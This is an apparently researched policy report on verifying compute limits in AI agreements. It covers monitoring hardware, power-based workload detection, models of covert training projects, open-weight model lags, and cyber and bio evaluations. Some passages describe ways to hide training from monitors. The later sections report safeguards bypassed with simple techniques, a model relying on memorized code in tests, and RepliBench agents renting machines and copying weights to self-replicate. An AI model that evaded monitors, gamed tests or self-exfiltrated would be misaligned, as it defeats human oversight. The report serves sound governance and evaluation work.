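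Two other proposals also try to limit what the inspector sees. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* would measure how well permitted work predicts each output, since better prediction leaves less room for hidden data. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* relies on the fact that in inference, the answer to one request can be reproduced separately from answers to others, whereas each step of a training run builds on the steps before it.

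As of April 2026, the traffic recorder existed only as a design. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya points to related equipment at Deutsche Börse, which uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange network, though the exchange does not have to assume that a hostile government is trying to defeat them. Cankaya thinks that to be commercially and politically acceptable, the complete system will have to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Only a pilot could show whether these targets are realistic.

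### Limits on communication between racks

Overseers could also make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast racks can exchange data. In ordinary training, chips constantly share updates to the model's weights, whereas answering text requests takes far less communication. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow link to everything else.

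Suppose the outside link carries 10 megabytes per second. Each token, or piece of text, leaves with about 200 bytes of packaging in the format Cankaya and colleagues assume, so the link could carry up to 50,000 tokens per second. But a full update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours to send. If the chips needed only 10 seconds to calculate each update, the limit would make training about 10,000 times slower.

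Newer training methods need much less communication. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, cite experiments that matched the performance of ordinary training with about 500 times less communication. That reduction would bring the slowdown in this example closer to 20-fold. The experiments used models of at most a billion parameters and only four servers with eight H100s each, so the saving may be smaller for larger models. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports simple experiments that support the basic difference between training and inference traffic, but it identifies better distributed training as the main threat.

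Bandwidth limits of this kind reveal few secrets, because inspectors need access to the building and cables but not to the code. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* adds that a cable's physical capacity still restricts data flows if security software fails. Inspectors would have to trust that nobody had altered the limiter or added another link. Scher and Thiergart think existing technology would need only minor modifications. A strict limit would burden services that send large files, such as generated video, more than others.

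An operator might still let training progress build up inside each rack and send it out slowly. Regularly erasing the racks' memory would interrupt this, if the inspector could verify the erasure. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests a method in which the inspector supplies a starting number and the machine uses it to calculate enough values to fill its memory. The inspector then requests values from random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. A machine that had kept other data would not have room for all the values.

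The deadline depends on the machine's speed. Amodo Design calculated that the machine's main processor could perform 40,900 of the required operations in a millisecond, so the company chose values that each take at least 65,536 operations to recalculate.

On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the program erased more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached drive. Amodo Design then measured speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and used them to estimate that erasing one tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, excluding disks. Writing to a single 1-terabyte disk took about 95 minutes, and the company estimates that a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk storage could take more than 24 hours. It expects less than one gibibyte, about a billion bytes, to remain unerased.

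The GB200 times are extrapolations, and Amodo Design had already corrected an earlier version that omitted part of the security requirement. If the times are right, a daily erasure without disks would take each tray out of service about 3% of the time. Keeping disks outside the racks would avoid the longer delay, but the company has not yet worked out how a data center would operate that way.

### Accounting for the remaining computing time

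The analog sensors in the third layer could reveal undeclared work even if its results never left the building. An inspector would estimate the site's total activity from its power use and compare it with the amount needed for the declared work. Any excess would be time available for undeclared work.

The acceptable difference depends on the size of the site. If 5% of the computation at a site with 10,000 H100s were unexplained, a year of hidden work could reach about 6 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the same percentage would allow about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, several times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

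Power measurements can also indicate what type of work a chip is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 930 five-second recordings of the power drawn by a single H200 as it ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data.

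The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of them, a detector caught the training at least 99% of the time without having seen that disguise before. It did worse on the fourth, which matters more than the average because an operator would need only one method that worked. The test also used a probe on one chip that took ten million measurements a second, far more detail than most inspections could get. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* predicts that inspectors will rarely have such close access. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines training hidden within declared inference, also using measurements from an H200.

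Rerunning declared work makes the power readings more useful, because the inspector learns how much power that work should have used. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), this step reduced the upper limit on hidden work by about 70%. The reduction depended on on-site sensors showing how the chips were operating. With only a power meter, declarations and reruns, the method did little to lower the limit.

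An alternative with less overhead uses readings that Nvidia chips already provide. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) bases its classifier on nine of them, including temperature, memory use and power, sampled once a second. Collecting them does not noticeably slow the chips, whereas one detailed monitoring tool adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. However, an operator could falsify readings from its own chips, so the method is better suited to a cloud company checking its customers than to one government checking another.

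Chips could eventually produce evidence that their owners cannot falsify. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected mode meant to keep code and data private even from the hardware's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that using this feature to certify workloads for a regulator still requires research. Expert estimates of what hardware-based verification between states would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility", according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

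### Work split across accounts and sites

An honest audit of one site can miss a training run that spans several. Seferis and Fist compare splitting up a run to splitting a bank transfer to avoid a reporting rule. A developer might train a model in successive jobs, run parts of the training in parallel under different accounts, or disguise the training as other work. Each job could fall below a compute threshold even if the total exceeds it.

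The proposal relies on cloud companies, which already record what hardware each customer rents, how long they use it and how much data moves in and out. The companies would verify customers' identities and report large jobs to one another or to a regulator, identifying customers by code instead of by name. Someone could then link related jobs and add up their computation.

Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they base this on scenario analysis and do not test it on real customer records. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can support the largest training runs. That may be true of a run in one place, but a run could also be divided among dozens of smaller providers. The proposal would also miss developers that use their own chips, and false identities could prevent investigators from linking the jobs.

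The paper's standard for success is also fairly lenient. It assumes that developers want to finish training within 18 months, and treats the method as "effectively safe" if it forces a violator to take three years or more, by which time other models would have overtaken the violator's model. That delay would help enforce a rule meant to keep a developer away from the frontier, but it would be less useful against a specific dangerous capability, such as help with making a weapon, which could do the same harm three years later.

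## Models of what a secret project could train

Every method described so far would leave some chips undetected, and how much that matters depends on what their holder could do with them. There is no public record of a state secretly training an advanced model in breach of an AI agreement, partly because no such agreement is in force. Researchers therefore model how fast a covert project would advance, starting from an assumed number of hidden chips. Their results are valid only if the assumptions are correct.

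### The Plan A model

The most detailed model accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 to illustrate a policy called Plan A. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A rather than predicting it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to declare their compute and pause new training. Research resumes in 2030 under joint rules, and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening.

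In *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the deal begins with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e declaring their holdings. Within a year, the two governments have accounted for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100e. They cannot trace about 1% of chip sales. Satellite images later reveal half of those chips, and the governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who hands over the rest. This is slightly more optimistic than Astral Codex Ten's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of chips. Both figures are judgments about what is plausible.

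A supplement on covert projects models a deliberate attempt to cheat, assuming that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both Chinese diversion and US enforcement are competent. It estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, with a median of about 0.5%, or 1.5 million H100e. The median implies a world stock of about 300 million H100e, which is roughly consistent with Hamamoto's numbers, where 2,800 H100e is 0.001% of the stock and the total is therefore 280 million.

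The story assumes a smaller project. One of its authors has put it at about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. That share is within the supplement's range, but the amount is only a third of the supplement's median of 1.5 million. Part of the difference may be that the median does not allow for the chance that someone discovers the project later. The 0.1% that readers sometimes take as the unmonitored share is the optimistic end of a fourteen-fold range.

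Estimates of current smuggling suggest that 500,000 is not an extreme assumption. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips already smuggled into China is 660,000 H100e. Those chips made up about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the supplement's range, so the model assumes much better enforcement than the United States managed in 2024 and 2025. However, smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, and a government would have to gather them before using them for one project.

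The size of the world's stock in 2029 is also uncertain. If it kept growing 3.3-fold a year from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, it would reach about 720 million by the start of 2029, and 0.25% of that would be 1.8 million.

### Share and amount

A quarter of one per cent sounds negligible, but 500,000 H100e can do a great deal of training. At 40% utilisation and the H100's peak 16-bit rate, the calculation for a year is

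*500,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^27 FLOP*

As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The hidden chips could perform about twelve times that in a year.

| Hidden H100e | Share of assumed world stock | FLOP in a year | Multiple of the largest run as of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280,000 (supplement's low end) | 0.1% of 280 million | 3.5 × 10^27 | 7 |
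| 500,000 (the story) | 0.25% of 200 million | 6 × 10^27 | 12 |
| 1.5 million (supplement's median) | About 0.5% of 280 million | 1.9 × 10^28 | 37 |
| 3.9 million (supplement's high end) | 1.4% of 280 million | 4.9 × 10^28 | About 100 |

A covert project would not use all of this compute on one model. If it used a fifth of a year's compute on a final training run and the rest on experiments, the final run would be about 2.5 times as large as the largest run of 2025. The project would still be far behind the 2029 frontier. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100e goes to AI research, which is 200 times what the covert project has.

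Whether 500,000 H100e is a lot therefore depends on what an overseer fears. A share of 0.25% is reassuring if the fear is that a cheating state will overtake everyone else. But if the fear is that someone will train a model able to help make a biological weapon, the absolute amount matters, not the share. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, mostly addresses the fear of being overtaken. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him, he argues that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centers that their owners could declare, and that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace.

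As the lawful stock of compute grows, the same unaccounted-for share represents more compute. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100e by 2034. Accounting for 99.9% of that would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would still leave 60 million H100e unaccounted for, three times the world stock at the end of 2025. To rule out a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.999%.

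### How fast the project would advance

The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to be slow because research needs compute for experiments. How slow it would be depends on how much research speeds up with more compute, which nobody has measured well. A project with one two-hundredth of the lawful world's research chips would need 200 years to match one year of the lawful world's progress if research speed were proportional to compute, or about 14 years if it rose only with the square root of compute. Hamamoto reports that the team calculated it would take more than a decade to turn the untracked compute into a decisive advantage.

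The project would also get some progress for free. Plan A requires companies to publish nearly all their AI research, so that outsiders can check it and no company can hide a dangerous breakthrough. A covert project could read it too. One of the authors has estimated how much progress would leak by assuming that half of it comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, whose results are stored in the model weights:

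*usable share of progress = 0.5 × share of algorithms leaked + 0.5 × share of weights leaked*

If companies published everything except their weights and some data, 67% of the algorithmic progress and 10% of the weights would leak, and the covert project could use about 38% of all progress. (The published table labels the 67% as "defended", but its totals follow only if 67% is the share that leaks.) Letting a small group of auditors see the research and pass on only agreed safety information would cut the usable share to 24%. Near-total secrecy would cut it to 7%, but the public and most regulators would learn almost nothing about how companies trained their models.

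RAND, an American research institute, warns that the theft of algorithmic insights could compress years of progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year, stealing methods that make training nine times more efficient saves the thief two years. Plan A therefore relies on larger training runs, instead of better algorithms, for most new capability, because governments can guard or switch off a data center but cannot recall a published algorithm. This is also why the scenario lets the lawful stock of compute grow so large.

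The remaining assumption is how long the project stays secret. The author who gave the figure of 500,000 thinks a project of that size would very probably be discovered. He is more confident in the scenario's position in 2040, when better lie detectors and verification technology have made everyone confident that no covert project exists. If the chance of discovery were a constant 5% a year, a project would have a 60% chance of staying secret for ten years. At 10% a year the chance would fall to 35%, and at 20% to 11%. A project that needs a decade would therefore probably be discovered before it finished at the two higher rates, but there is no record of past AI projects to show which rate is realistic.

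Based on these considerations, another author estimates a risk of around 20% that, under Plan A, a covert project overtakes the participants or comes close enough to force them to respond. This is a personal judgement informed by the model, and it is high for a plan whose inventory is supposed to find 98–99% of chips.

### A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an international agreement that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The 10^24 limit is about one five-hundredth of the compute used in the largest run in Epoch AI's September 2025 data.

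The level is low because the agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need, and the amount falls as algorithms improve, so a ceiling near the present frontier would leave little margin for error. The drafters accept that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, giving up the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They also see some risk that it would help authoritarian governments, but they think all this is preferable to a race.

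The limit of 16 H100s fits these ceilings fairly well. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24, so a person with one small unmonitored cluster could not practically break the main prohibition.

A state with a hidden stock of chips could break a training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP almost at once. The 500,000 H100e in the Plan A story would pass it in about 84 minutes. Lowering a ceiling does not slow a project that ignores it, and violations become harder to find because much smaller sites can exceed the limit. About 80 H100s could exceed 10^24 FLOP in a year. Satellite images could not reveal a site that small, so an agreement with this ceiling would have to rely on informants and on tracking individual chips from the factory.

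A low ceiling also increases the relative value of cheating. Under Plan A, the covert project competes with lawful developers who have 200 times its compute. Under the institute's agreement, lawful runs stop at 10^24 FLOP, and a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e could perform 6,000 times that much computation in a year. A member of the AI Futures Project makes a similar point about any long shutdown. He imagines a covert project with 100,000 chips that makes its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient between 2030 and 2040, while everyone else makes no progress. He thinks the same project would confer little advantage under Plan A.

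### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

Because better algorithms reduce the computation that a given capability needs, a fixed ceiling permits more and more capable models. The time until a ceiling allows what the frontier could do on the day it was set is

*years = ln(frontier FLOP ÷ ceiling FLOP) ÷ ln(yearly improvement factor)*

The result depends heavily on the improvement factor, about which researchers disagree. RAND gives about threefold a year, from language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, for which the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved roughly every eight months. Other estimates are about sixfold, or between 16-fold and 60-fold. Starting from a frontier of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, they imply the following:

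| Yearly improvement | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches the 2025 frontier | Years until 10^22 FLOP does |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 6-fold | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 16-fold | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 2.6 |

At the slowest estimated rate of algorithmic progress, the institute's main ceiling would hold back capabilities beyond the 2025 frontier for more than five years. At the fastest, it would hold them back for about 18 months, hardly longer than a treaty might take to negotiate. The estimates may not all measure the same thing. A small new model may match a large old one partly because it learned from a stronger model's answers, and whether that counts as algorithmic progress greatly affects the result. For a treaty, it probably should count as long as stronger models remain available to copy.

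These rates might not continue under an agreement, because they come from years when developers had rapidly growing compute for testing ideas and could freely share their findings. The covert project that improves its algorithms 10-fold to 100-fold in a decade advances only 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year. At 1.6-fold a year, it would take about 13 years before a model trained at the 10^24 ceiling could match the 2025 frontier. Because better algorithms would erode the ceiling in this way, the institute's draft would also restrict some AI research. But a ban on research is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, and a state that is already hiding chips would presumably ignore it.

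One remedy is to lower the ceiling as algorithms improve. With sixfold progress per year, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 5 × 10^21 within three years to permit the same capability. By then, some training runs that were originally only monitored would be forbidden, and a cluster of 16 H100s could break the limit in about nine days. According to Hamamoto, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, concedes that agreements like Plan A stop working once academic-grade hardware can train dangerous AI.

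### Training across scattered sites

The calculations above assume that the hidden chips could all train one model together. That used to require a single large data center, but researchers have been reducing the need for one. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398* that Google DeepMind had found a way to split a training run among distant data centers using about 100 times less bandwidth. This is a smaller reduction than the 500-fold one in the small-model experiments that Seferis and Fist cite.

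These results do not show that a state could train a frontier model this way. Small models are easier to split up, and using less bandwidth does not solve the other problems of coordinating many sites, such as waiting for the slowest one.

Dividing 500,000 H100e into 50 sites of 10,000 would reduce each site to the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellite images become unreliable. But each site needs its own staff, suppliers and electricity connection. If every site independently had a 5% chance of discovery each year, the chance of at least one being discovered within a year would be 92%. Assuming independence overstates this chance, because a government could protect all its sites in the same way. Still, smaller sites mainly help a project hide from satellites and do much less to protect it from informants. The Plan A estimates would change most if scattered sites proved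 both efficient to train on and hard for employees to recognise as parts of one project.

### Cheating in secret and leaving in the open

Several critics think the attention to covert projects is misplaced because a party is more likely to leave the deal openly or let it decay. Friedman cites the scenario's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years, compared with the 20% risk from a covert project. The researcher who gave the 20% figure agrees that breakdown is the bigger danger. He expects a successful covert project to have slightly worse outcomes than a breakdown, but not by enough to offset its lower probability.

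*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the scenario, argues that breakdown might be so likely because Plan A describes in detail how each side could destroy the other's compute after a breach but gives no procedure for settling a dispute before that point. In one episode, regulators disagree about whether a new training method is safe, and the American and Chinese presidents bargain and threaten each other until one gives way. The review argues that a government probably would not expose much of its economy to a rival on those terms. It adds that radar can show whether a country has launched missiles, whereas experts would argue over whether an AI project had become dangerous.

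An open breach would also involve far more compute than a secret one. A country that left Plan A would keep, at least briefly, its share of a lawful stock of hundreds of millions or billions of H100e. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that even a few days' delay in detecting this could be too long, because the country might complete most of a rapid advance, or copy its weights elsewhere, before anyone could stop it.

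That exchange leads some readers to prefer destroying chips and chip factories. One of them, in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, estimates that rebuilding the supply chain would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to restore a broken agreement. He is also less worried about covert projects. He thinks governments that feared AI enough to dismantle the chip industry would probably not want to build AI in secret, and that espionage would have a more than 70% chance of exposing a project that tried.

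Another participant replied that fear of AI does not remove the incentive to cheat. Each country could gain power over the other by building an AI somewhat more capable than the level that would be best for both. If both believed AI to be very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain by slightly exceeding it. The first reader answered that states sometimes keep their commitments even when cheating would benefit them. The answer depends on how governments behave, which cannot be determined by modeling chips and algorithms. The Plan A estimates mostly describe what a competent project could achieve if a government attempted one.

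Chip failure may limit a hidden project more reliably than good faith. The same reader believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use, and a covert project could not easily replace them if production had stopped or every new chip were tracked. He offers no data for the five years, and the results depend heavily on the failure rate. If 10% of the chips failed each year, the project with 100,000 chips in 2030 would have about 35,000 left by 2040. If 20% failed each year, it would have about 11,000, and a hundredfold improvement in its algorithms would bring its effective capacity to only about eleven times the original.

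## Capability tests of open, copied and unreleased models

Estimates of what hidden chips could train assume that their holder has to train its own model. Running a model that someone else trained takes far fewer chips, so even an actor too small to appear in any chip count can have a capable model.

Compute is a poor guide to capability even among developers who train their own models. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2, and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147.4. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26, or 86 times as much. Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out six and a half months later, but even if algorithms improved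 60-fold a year, that would explain only about a tenfold difference in compute.

At 40% utilisation, 500 H100s could perform 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP in about eleven months. This estimate excludes the experiments that precede a final run. A site with 500 H100s would draw only about half a megawatt, too little for analysts to pick it out in satellite images. Kimi K2.5 and two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

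### Open weights, theft and imitation

To obtain or imitate a model that others trained, an actor can download open weights, steal private ones, or train its own model on the other model's answers. There is much more evidence about downloading than about the other two routes.

Once a developer publishes weights, it cannot take them back. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them where nobody is monitoring. If an authority later seized the developer's copy, the others would remain in circulation.

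Use of these models has grown quickly. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarizes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. The figure covers one service, and some Chinese models are closed, but most of the largest open-weight models are Chinese. Most people can't run the biggest ones on their own machines, so users rent them from hosting companies. A host could watch for misuse, but Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can become a host, and a customer rejected by one host can try another.

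There is little public evidence about theft. The best-known case is a leak in 2023, when Meta gave researchers access to its first Llama model and someone posted the weights online within days. American developers are worried enough about Chinese theft and imitation to have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against them, but their request doesn't establish how much anyone has stolen. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, and a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on a single disk.

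Imitation, or distillation, leaves more traces because the imitator has to send questions to the original model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with the developers it accused. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 16 billion, a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens used to train a large model. But good answers can be very useful in the last stages of training, so their small share of the data is not a reliable measure of how much they helped.

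The White House stepped up its own accusations in July 2026 and hinted at sanctions. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware). Developers have generally complained of terms-of-service violations rather than copyright infringement, because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model. No published test separates what a Chinese model learned by imitation from what its developer achieved independently.

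### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually express the difference between open-weight and closed models as a lag in months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. It considered the open model to have caught up if that model scored higher than the leading one in at least 5% of calculations with resampled benchmark results. The average lag was four months, compared with three months for 2023 to October 2025. The four-month average would rise to six if the open model had to have the higher score outright.

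The measured lag depends as much on the starting date as on the statistical test. Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out on November 18, 2025. Under the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind on its release day. But GPT-5, which it had overtaken, was already more than eight months old. UK AISI counts from the release of the matched model, so its figures and Epoch AI's are not directly comparable.

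Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so "four months behind" understates the gap.

Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. Developers can more easily tune a model to public tests, which they can see, than to private ones. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, some of which may run them badly.

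The lag also varies by task and by model. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) matched the Chinese company's June 2026 model to one from December 2025 overall, but to one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports the result of a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) applies an Epoch AI index to cyber skills alone.

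| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
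| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

### Cyber skills

UK AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The second is a set of simulated networks that a model has to attack without help. An attack on one of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model that was released seven months before it and was not the best at the time, so its lag on this test was longer than the 4 to 7 month range.

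UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. But the two Chinese models matched closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber ability the institute had seen. UK AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those advances.

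Moonshot's Kimi K3 provided an early test in July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of the attack "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. In a test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The leading closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

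One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. An attacker who could retry freely might not need a high rate, since 22 independent attempts at 10% each would give a 90% chance of at least one success. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so retrying is much easier there than in a well-defended company. Retrying is also cheap. UK AISI estimates that one full run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they resembled.

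The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. This is plausible because closed developers train their public models to refuse much offensive cyber work, which leaves imitators fewer examples to learn from. Less training on cyber tasks could also explain the weakness.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then tested the released model and, in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, compared it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never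 got past those of the protected Claude models.

Barry's estimate of a six- to seven-month gap is less alarming, because counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement gives January or February 2026, well before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular also found a substantial gap. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* adds that leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations, though the sets of scenarios differed.

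Irregular's results also show how a test can overstate ability. In a separate exercise on finding flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on code memorized from training in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that relies on memorized code may do much worse on software that was not in its training data.

Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Z.ai, but the weak safeguards matter even if their comparison with Mythos Preview is too generous. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' protections before measuring them. An outsider cannot do that, so the best tool available to a criminal may be an open model that is several months behind. Defenders also benefit from open models. When closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July break-in, it used one of Z.ai's open models.

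### What a lag means for a limit

If regulators restrict a capability at the leading closed developers on the day it appears, and open models continue to follow four to seven months behind, the restriction delays public access by about that long. Defenders can use the time to repair software, as Anthropic's partners did when they used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. To prevent public access altogether, the restriction would also have to apply to open-model developers before they published the weights.

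A lag measured while everyone is advancing cannot be used to predict what would happen if the leaders stopped. Open developers might catch up within months, or they might slow down because they would have no newer model to imitate and would have to pay for more of the research themselves. No developer has yet stopped for long enough to test either possibility. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that tighter limits on distillation and rented chips could widen the gap to nine months.

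A general lag also does not show how far behind a model is in a particular dangerous capability. UK AISI warns that its cyber results do not support conclusions about other capabilities, and Epoch AI's index averages over many tasks, most of them harmless. A regulator worried about biological weapons therefore needs evidence about biological capabilities.

### Biological assistance

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that AI models already outperform people with doctorates on written biology tests that involve answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. On some questions, models exceed the expert baseline by up to 60%.

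The main evidence on AI assistance with laboratory work is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

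Those percentages correspond to about four and five people. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a reduction of about 9 percentage points to an increase of about 6. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit for novices but not a near doubling of the completion rate. It would have needed more than 600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, which may mean that the models helped people make progress without getting them through the whole sequence.

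The trial took place in mid-2025, and anyone can now download a model with a higher general score than the leading models of that time. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, compared with 147.3 for OpenAI's o3 and 146.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial's reassuring result is therefore a weak basis for decisions about current models, although a higher general score does not prove that a model is more useful in a laboratory. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The trial also provides little evidence about people with laboratory training, who might benefit more because they already have the manual skills.

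### AI agents as actors

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or using websites, with little human direction. To control compute independently, an agent would have to obtain machines or the money for them, copy a model's weights onto the machines, and keep them running after people noticed.

UK AISI's RepliBench (Black and colleagues, 2025) tests these skills separately, with 86 tasks in 20 groups. Given ten attempts per task, the best model at the time had a success rate of at least 50% in 15 of the groups. It could rent cloud machines and copy weights out of a weakly protected system, but it struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies of itself. The institute later reported that success on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

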